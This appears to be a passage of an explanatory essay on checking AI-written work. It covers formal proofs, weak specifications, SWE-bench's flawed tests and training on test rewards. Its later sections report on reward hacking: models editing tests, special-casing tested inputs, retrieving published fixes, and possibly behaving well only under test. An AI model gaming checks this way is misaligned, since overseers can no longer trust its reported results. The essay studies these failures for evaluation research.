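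AWS gives customers ways to test the translations. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends one set of tests for the rules and another for the translation of questions and answers. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), the service can also write test questions itself, based on the customer's document. This saves work, but if a model misreads a sentence in the document, it may make the same mistake when it writes the test, and the wrong rule would then pass.

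A newer feature diagnoses failed tests and proposes changes to the rules. Like the loop that revises a Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, this could produce rules that pass every test but don't express the policy. The customer has to approve each change before it takes effect, but this only helps if someone who knows the policy compares the new rule with the original document.

Even a careful review of the rules does not check how the models translate each question and answer. A mathematician can read a formal statement once and rely on it from then on, but every exchange with a chatbot needs a new translation. If a chatbot handled 10,000 questions a day and the models mistranslated 1% of them, the service would check 100 exchanges a day against the wrong facts, and no employee would have time to read all 10,000. AWS says the checks can help detect ambiguous answers. For the passenger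 who bought a ticket "yesterday", it is safest to withhold the answer and ask for the time of purchase.

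## Software delivered with a machine-checked proof

A program needs only one formal specification, whereas chatbot answers must each be translated into logic separately. A proof that the program meets this specification covers every input the program will receive, and the user can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote the program.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this arrangement, called *proof-carrying code*, long before AI wrote software. They began with outside code that runs inside the core of an operating system, where a fault can corrupt the whole computer. In their *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), the operating system publishes a safety policy, and the code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the general method, which needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority.

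Suppose the policy lets a program read only a table of 100 cells, numbered 0 to 99.

1. The checker goes through the program and lists what must be true for it to obey the policy. If an instruction reads cell i, then i must be between 0 and 99 whenever the program reaches that instruction.
2. The checker confirms that the supplier's proof establishes everything on the list. The proof might use the fact that the program tests i first and skips the instruction if i is out of range.
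3. If the proof passes, the computer runs the program at full speed, with no further checks.

As with an exported Lean proof, an attacker gains nothing by altering the program on its way to the user, because the checker accepts the altered program only if the proof is still valid for it.

A program that does nothing also satisfies this policy, so anyone who wants the software to be useful as well as harmless needs a fuller specification.

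### A sorting function

Suppose someone asks an AI model for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. The model could answer in Lean:

```
def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (l : List Nat) :
    (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, so the proof takes one step, and the kernel accepts it.

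The specification must relate the output to the input, but some obvious ways of doing this are still too weak. The table shows what a wrong program could return for the list 3, 1, 3.

| Condition added to "in order" | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | An empty list |
| Both of the above | 1, 1, 1 |
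| The same numbers occur in both, ignoring repeats | 1, 3 |

The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing exactly as often as before. In Lean, this is `(sort l).Perm l`. Adding it makes 1, 3, 3 the only output that passes, and every other input list of numbers also has exactly one correct output.

The specification still doesn't limit the running time. A function could try every rearrangement until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. Lean would accept a proof about this function because it eventually finishes.

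Sorting records instead of numbers leaves another gap. If a hospital sorts patients by age, the specification allows two 40-year-olds to appear in either order. A list that was already alphabetical could therefore lose its alphabetical order within each age.

### How well models write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine models on most of them. The models had to write both the program and the proof. The specifications were for Lean, Dafny (a programming language designed for verification) and Verus (a tool that verifies Rust programs). In Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints to the program and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. This saves work, but the solver must also be trusted.

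At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the main Lean tasks. The best single model for each language succeeded on 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. On most tasks, a model had five tries and saw the error messages from its previous try.

Bursuc and colleagues' software rejected placeholders such as `sorry` and stopped models from rewriting the specification. They had also translated many specifications from one language to another, and used a language model to compare the translations with the originals. But when they inspected a random sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so nearly a quarter of the proofs established something other than what the task was meant to require. Some of the programs were trivial, such as returning an empty list, which satisfied a weak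 specification.

Those success rates are now far out of date. In October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues) reported results for Claude Fable 5, using software that lets the model hand parts of a proof to copies of itself. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. The table compares these results with the results the paper lists for general-purpose models from early 2026.

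| Benchmark | Tasks | General models, early 2026 | Claude Fable 5, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 11–20% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri (classical algorithms) | 77 | 5–18% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 11–24% | 79% of the 143 tasks that ran |
| NTP4VC (conditions from industrial projects) | 600 | 0–2% | 99.5% |

For the October figures, the model received a fixed statement that a program meets its specification, and a task counted as "resolved" if the model proved the statement or proved it false. The figures are therefore not purely success rates for verified code. For NTP4VC, the model produced 588 proofs and nine refutations. An earlier system from the company Harmonic proved 160 of the 189 VERINA statements and refuted 23, so about one in eight of the statements was false and a score of 100% can't mean 189 correct programs.

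Because these benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one called AEGIS. AI agents wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote specifications for them. Numbers in these programs have a maximum size, so a proof may also have to show that no sum exceeds it. The system proved 52.7% of 2,000 sampled statements when given 30 minutes for each. The rate fell from 67% on easy puzzles to 38% on hard ones.

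In AEGIS, one agent wrote each specification and a separate agent proved it, so the prover couldn't choose an easier statement. The researchers also filtered out trivial specifications and tried sample inputs to catch false ones. Even with these precautions, a specification may not capture the whole puzzle, and many deliberately cover only one property, such as the size of the output.

Most of these benchmarks use short programs, but *P³* (2026) introduces a benchmark built from real software libraries on GitHub. Models must write both the code and the proof.

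### Who checks the specification

CLEVER also tests whether models can write the specification themselves. A model reads a prose description, writes a formal version, and must then prove that version equivalent to one written by a person. In the original 2025 tests, models completed the whole process, including a verified program, for only one of the 161 tasks.

Much of the difficulty came from the benchmark, CLEVER. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit its 161 human-written specifications and found that 80 were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

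In 15 cases, the specification used "and" where it should have used "if … then". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the function returns its largest number" might become "the list isn't empty and the function returns its largest number". No program can satisfy the second version on an empty list, so anyone trying to prove that a correct program meets the specification would notice the mistake.

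As with theorems, a specification that is too weak is harder to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 produced verified programs for 34 tasks with flawed specifications, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi K2.5 for 24. Comparing two specifications of the same task exposed most of the flawed ones, while attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half.

The comparison was also flawed. It required a proof that any program satisfying one specification also satisfies the other, and vice versa. This is trivially true when no program can satisfy either specification, however different the two are. Two of Claude's accepted proofs were of this kind.

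Another 13 tasks had prose descriptions with more than one reasonable reading. Of the tasks without other defects, Claude completed the whole process for 96% if we count every specification that it judged a fair reading of the prose, and for 38% if its specification also had to be equivalent to the human-written one. The first figure relies on a model's judgement, though Sosso and colleagues inspected its work. The second penalises Claude for disagreeing with human-written specifications that were often wrong.

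A simpler way to check a specification is to test it on examples. For the list 3, 1, 2, a specification of sorting should accept the output 1, 2, 3 and reject an empty list. The weak specification above accepts both, so testing it only on correct outputs would not reveal the flaw. *AuXSpec* (2026) explains that earlier work in Lean turned each example into a theorem to prove. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) instead makes the specification executable, so a program can run it on examples.

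*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a specification that passes every test of this kind but accepts none of the inputs the program is supposed to handle. A specification can do this with an "if" whose condition is not met, as in the misstated twin prime conjecture. For example, every program satisfies "if the list has fewer than zero numbers, the output is the same numbers in order".

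People have to do some of the checking because only the user knows what the user wants, as Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026). Lahiri cites a study in which developers correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time when the model also generated tests, compared with 40% when it didn't. Participants in a roundtable, reported in *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), expect AI to infer specifications and developers to judge whether they are right. They also observed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny, and developers may treat specifications the same way.

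### Faults outside the verified part

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing files. AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. According to Lean, it passed zlib's test suite, and one of its main theorems says that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

That theorem alone has the same weakness as the first sorting specification, because a program that "compressed" files by copying them unchanged would satisfy it. The test suite and further proofs about the compression format cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

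*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent look for faults. In about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the program on more than 105 million inputs.

They found no memory faults in the verified code. Lean's design probably deserves much of the credit, because it prevents many such faults even in programs without proofs. But the tools did find two faults elsewhere:

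- **The archive reader.** Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve enough memory.
- **Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number the computer could represent, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes of memory.

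The first fault affected only lean-zip, but the second was in the trusted base of every Lean program.

The author compares this with CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. A 2011 study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Besides a specification and a proof, the proposal requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

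Suppose an AI system designs a controller for filling a 100-litre tank, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. According to the world model, water enters at no more than 5 litres a minute when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and the gauge is never off by more than 2 litres. The controller reads the gauge once a minute and opens the valve only if the gauge shows less than 90 litres. The true level is then below 92 litres, so it will be below 97 at the next reading. A simple program can check this proof regardless of who designed the controller.

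If the valve jams open, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every relevant effect and to err on the side of caution. If the model included the chance of a jam, the guarantee would be an upper limit on the probability of an overflow.

They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present situation with early bridge-building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

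### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

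Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from, and when Google researchers mapped one-millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

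Dalrymple and colleagues do not ask for exact simulation. The tank's controller needs an upper limit on the flow of water, not the position of every molecule. But this helps only where people know a safe limit, and nobody has one for the harm an arbitrary DNA sequence could do. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar point, noting that about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

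One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a broader goal than the one proposed. The proposed goal includes machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and people could prove that the machine never makes anything on the list. The machine would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Dickson's other main objection is that engineers can estimate failure rates but can't guarantee them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow probabilistic guarantees. But if the estimated chance of a jammed valve comes from tests on valves, the guarantee is no more reliable than those tests, and may fail if conditions change. The proof can still combine such figures correctly and show which assumptions matter.

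Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. He focused on protecting infrastructure from attack. An untrusted AI could supply designs with proofs attached, much as programs come with proofs in Necula's method.

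Another commenter agreed that one could prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but doubted that one could prove it harmless to everything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. Ruling this out would require a model of every system the program could reach. Another objection was that a hostile AI could build its own facilities outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro acknowledged that this could be a huge problem.

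Omohundro also reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. AI has reached that level, as the Riemann proof shows, but being better at writing proofs doesn't supply the missing biology.

### What the projects have delivered

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed at first. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and transport. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check those guarantees.

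By late 2025, ARIA had abandoned a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were on course to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids and water supplies.

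In May 2026, Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had moved £18 million from the cancelled work to tools for modelling and proof, and no longer thought international agreement on gatekeepers was likely in time. The programme will run until the end of 2027, with cybersecurity as its first application. Demonstrations on important real systems were still a goal in May.

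Cybersecurity suits the method because people can describe software exactly, which they can't do for a human body. Ammann cites a precedent, an earlier American military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. Writing the proofs for such components by hand took too much work for large systems, but AI has made this much easier.

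World models have advanced less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them among its research goals but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn their own world models in a form people can analyse mathematically. It cites early work in which researchers could measure how far a learned, simplified model departs from the environment, but presents the complete system as a vision for future research.

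## Code judged by running tests: SWE-bench Verified

Most software has no formal specification to be proved against, so programmers test it by running it on examples and comparing the results with the ones they expect. A set of these tests serves as a checker. AI companies use tests to train models to write code and to measure how well they do it. For about a year and a half, the standard measure was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks.

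### How the benchmark checks a patch

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, somebody had reported a problem and a developer had fixed it, adding or changing some tests along the way. The benchmark reuses this history:

1. The model receives the problem report and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.
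3. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The other group passes on the old code and should still pass, unless the patch has broken something.
4. If every test passes, the patch counts as correct.

Nobody reads the patch, so a fault counts only if a test reveals it. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, has to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, but the benchmark's test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues report in *SWE-ABS* (2026) that 25 AI-written patches left out the conversion and passed. Those patches would fail if a website's settings gave the password as the number 12345.

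### What "Verified" meant

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks. Some were unfair because the description was vague or the tests required details that the description left out. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people judging each one, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the result as a "human-validated subset".

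"Verified" therefore describes the tasks, not the solutions. Reviewers mainly looked for faults that made models look worse than they were, such as tests that reject correct patches. They did much less about tests that accept wrong patches, which make models look better than they are. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

### Wrong patches that pass

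*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests and ran them on patches that had already passed the original ones. When a patch and the developer's fix gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. One task required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test data had gaps in both columns, and one patch that passed gave an error whenever only one column had a gap.

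The same researchers found mistakes in the benchmark's own software. After the tests run, a short program reads the log to see which ones passed. Each project has its own version, averaging about 23 lines, and some versions misread any entry that ran onto a second line. These mistakes had apparently gone unnoticed even though the programs were short enough to read easily. Correcting them exposed 79 patches that the benchmark had wrongly recorded as passing.

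*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three AI tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed while making the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's existing test files, 68 of the patches failed. One had changed how Django encodes session data so that it no longer matched the code that decodes it.

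Wang and colleagues then had a language model look for tests on which a patch and the developer's fix behaved differently, and it found such tests for 260 patches. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, because the problem report may not specify which behaviour is right. They inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. They estimate that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, counting every undecided case as right. If every undecided case were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

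SWE-ABS searched more aggressively for wrong patches that pass the existing tests. A language model wrote such patches, then wrote new tests to catch them. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

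| How researchers rechecked the patches | Passing patches | Rejected or flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the developers' own tests | 877 | 68 | 8% |
| UTBoost's extra tests, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 584 | 92 | 16% |
| SWE-ABS's extra tests | 11,041 | 2,184 | 20% |
| Any difference from the developer's fix | 877 | 260 | 30% |

The number of wrong patches that researchers find depends heavily on how they check. Of the 260 patches that behaved differently, 215 had passed all the developers' tests. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches in the SWE-ABS study, about 1%. SWE-ABS probably missed some wrong patches too.

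### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program gives wrong results on a fraction f of the inputs it will receive in use, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same distribution. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A fault that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected in 100 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and in 300 tests with probability about 0.05.

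| Share of inputs with wrong results | Survives 10 tests | Survives 100 tests | Survives 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

For a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects a fraction f of inputs, testers need about 3/f tests, or three million if the fault affects one input in a million. Running that many tests is feasible for a sorting function, because a program can check every output. For most software, somebody has to work out the right result for each input, which researchers call the *test-oracle problem*. UTBoost and SWE-ABS avoided this problem by using the developer's fix as a guide to the right results, which works only on problems that somebody has already solved.

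Even 300 random tests may be too few if the generator is usually wrong. If one attempt in a thousand is right and every wrong program fails on 1% of inputs, about 98% of the accepted programs are wrong, by the formula for retrying until something passes.

These figures also assume that testers pick inputs at random. Developers usually pick them by hand. A skilled tester tries likely trouble spots, such as an empty list, and may find in five tests a fault that 500 random inputs would miss. But similar tests add very little, and a thousand more text passwords would not have caught the Django fault. SWE-bench's tests are especially narrow because developers wrote them to confirm a particular fix, not to tell right patches from wrong ones in general.

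If the generator can see the tests, the formula doesn't apply, because it assumes that the choice of tests is unrelated to where the program goes wrong. A program that stored the expected answers to 300 visible tests would pass all of them, however many other inputs it got wrong.

Revising a program until it passes has a similar but weaker effect. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 449 tasks in which models could see a set of AI-written tests, but the benchmark's own tests were hidden. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first produced 229 patches that passed the visible tests, of which 50 failed the hidden ones. After it revised its work using the visible results, 251 patches passed the visible tests, of which 64 failed the hidden ones. Revision added 22 patches that passed the visible tests, but only eight that passed both sets. For GPT-4o,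 the figures were 22 and nine.

### Correct patches that fail

Weak tests raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

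- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%).** These insist on one way of solving the problem. One task asks for a diagram tool to show type information. The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a patch that does the job under another name fails.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%).** These check for things the description doesn't ask for. One task describes a single fault in an algebra library, but the developer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three.
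- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. But Wu and colleagues point out that the 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had memorized them. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from Django's release notes. The projects are public, so their code and fixes can end up in training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details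 of the description for some tasks.

OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark, urged other companies to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks from Scale AI.

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it. In eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, and a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. The two reviews disagreed most about tests too weak to catch incomplete work, which the engineers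 reported in 9.4% of tasks and the agent review in 4.1%. AI reviewers may therefore miss weak tests more often than strict ones.

SWE-bench Verified is still in use, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

Strengthening weak tests can make them too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests that SWE-ABS had added and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, they required something specific to the developer's fix. They rewrote or removed those tests before calculating their results. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so most of the rejections don't depend on the repairs.

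### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A project may not want a patch even if it works perfectly. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real contributions. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter a project. The patches covered 95 tasks from three of the benchmark's projects and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

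The maintainers, who did not know which patches came from people, also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They would have accepted only 68% of these fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

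Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests that only run the code can't detect. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of patches that maintainers would accept barely changed. Maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches only for poor code quality.

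METR does not regard this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers, too, worked without the automatic checks they normally use. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were much larger, with human fixes averaging over 500 lines instead of about 17, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

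The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of them. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of tasks are flawed, because a sample of 27 can't rule out a true rate as high as 19%, and a patch that fails a flawed test may still be wrong.

### Training on test results

Faults that distort a benchmark's scores can also change how a model behaves if they occur in training. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on tasks that a program can check. For code, the model attempts a task several times, and a program runs the tests on each attempt. Training then makes attempts like those that passed more likely, and attempts like those that failed less likely. No person has to judge the results, so developers can repeat this on a huge number of tasks.

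The reward depends only on the tests. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), training reinforces anything that earns the reward, whether it is a real solution or behaviour that defeats the task's purpose. Researchers call the latter *reward hacking*.

Shortcuts matter most on hard tasks, where real solutions are rare. If 1% of a model's attempts use a shortcut that passes the tests and another 1% are real solutions, half of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts. If the tests are so strict that every real solution fails, all of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts. In a benchmark, a test that rejects correct work only lowers the model's score, but in training it can teach the model to use shortcuts.

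How developers choose training tasks can make this worse. A model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, because every attempt earns the same reward, so developers prefer tasks it solves some of the time. This would normally exclude an impossible task, but once a shortcut begins to work on it, the task looks like one the model is just learning to solve.

The same shortcut may also work on thousands of tasks, while each task needs a largely different real solution. Training could therefore strengthen a general habit of looking for shortcuts faster than it improves the model's programming.

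### How often models pass without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this habit by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. Models are instructed to follow the task description, so any program that passes the changed tests has violated the instructions.

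GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models changed the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest. More capable models generally passed more of the altered tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

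*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, reports that among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. The rate for Claude Mythos Preview was lower than for any earlier model.

Models can also pass by finding an already published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. On SWE-bench Pro, 63% of the successful solutions from Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. An AI agent made these judgements, but scores also dropped sharply when Cursor removed the projects' later history and restricted internet access, which supports the audit's finding.

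A model may still remember an answer that has been removed from its surroundings. The security company Endor Labs confirmed cheating by Claude Fable 5 on 38 of 200 security-related coding tasks. Nearly all of it was reproducing fixes from training data, which no instruction can prevent. Whether this is cheating is debatable. Gui counts remembering a fix as honest work, which would put the cheating rate close to zero. Either way, a remembered fix doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem by itself.

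A new bug has no published fix for a model to reproduce, so the 63% mainly shows how far the benchmark overstated the model's ability. The ImpossibleBench rates are more relevant to everyday work, where an agent can usually see and change a project's tests.

### What reduces the rates

Clearer instructions help, but their effect varies widely. Giving the model a way to stop and report a problem with the task also helps. The table shows how often models passed impossible tasks before and after such changes.

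| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench tasks | 55% | 50% |
| Instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Instruction not to cheat | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
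| Option to ask for human help | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for human help | o3, SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |

Stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but made little difference on realistic ones. Giving it the option to ask for help reduced cheating on the realistic problems much more, possibly because the model no longer had to keep submitting answers until something passed. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Letting models try again after a failure raised their average score on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

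Zhong and colleagues also had language models review the work. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is longer and spread over several files.

Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, though it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. The near-zero rate doesn't show that models stopped looking for shortcuts, because a model can hardly match a false answer it has never seen. Making the tests read-only preserved scores on the ordinary tasks and prevented models from changing the tests, but other kinds of cheating continued.

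Gui tested recent models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with the tests hidden and every copy of the answer removed. Nearly every model still searched for the existing fix at some point. The models usually tried to solve the task themselves first and searched when they got stuck, and they rarely searched on easier tasks. Gui believes they learned to do this in training environments that left the answer within reach. That explanation fits the results, but it remains a conjecture because Gui studied only finished models.

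A programmer can let an agent use some tests while it works and hold back others for a single run at the end. If the held-back tests use random inputs, the formula for random testing applies again, because the agent could not have fitted its program to them. But if the agent revises its patch after a failure, the tests have become part of its guidance, as Wu and colleagues note, and the programmer needs new ones for the next final check.

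## Splitting harder tasks into parts that can be checked

A program can check whether a patch passes its tests, but it can't do the same for a cover letter or a research plan. Such tasks may still have parts that a program can check. If someone asks for a 200-word letter that mentions a start date, code can count the words and look for the date, though it can't determine whether the letter would impress an employer.

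Researchers have tried to extend simple checks to these tasks in two ways. One is to break a request into separate requirements and write a small program for each requirement that code can test. The other is to have two AI systems argue about an answer until their disagreement is small enough to check.

### Checklists as training rewards

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the first method to 130,000 requests that people had typed into chatbots. The aim is to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to follow instructions better:

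1. Four small models answer each request, with varying success. A model with 72 billion parameters reads their answers and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. It also gives each question a weight.
2. A model decides whether a short Python program could test each question exactly, and writes the program if so.
3. The model in training writes two answers to the request. The 72-billion-parameter model acts as judge and scores both answers on every question from 0 to 100. If a question has a program, the program's verdict counts as 0 or 100, and the question's score is the average of the program's and the judge's.
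4. The weighted scores determine which answer is better, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like that one.

The trained model improved on all five benchmarks. One of these, FollowBench, consists of requests with up to five constraints. The table shows how often the model met every constraint after training with different rewards, with separate results for format and content constraints.

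| Source of the reward | All types | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Judge scores the whole answer | 70.3% | – | – |
| Checklist, programs only | 73.6% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| Checklist, judge only | 73.8% | 68.7% | 55.2% |
| Checklist, both | 75.3% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

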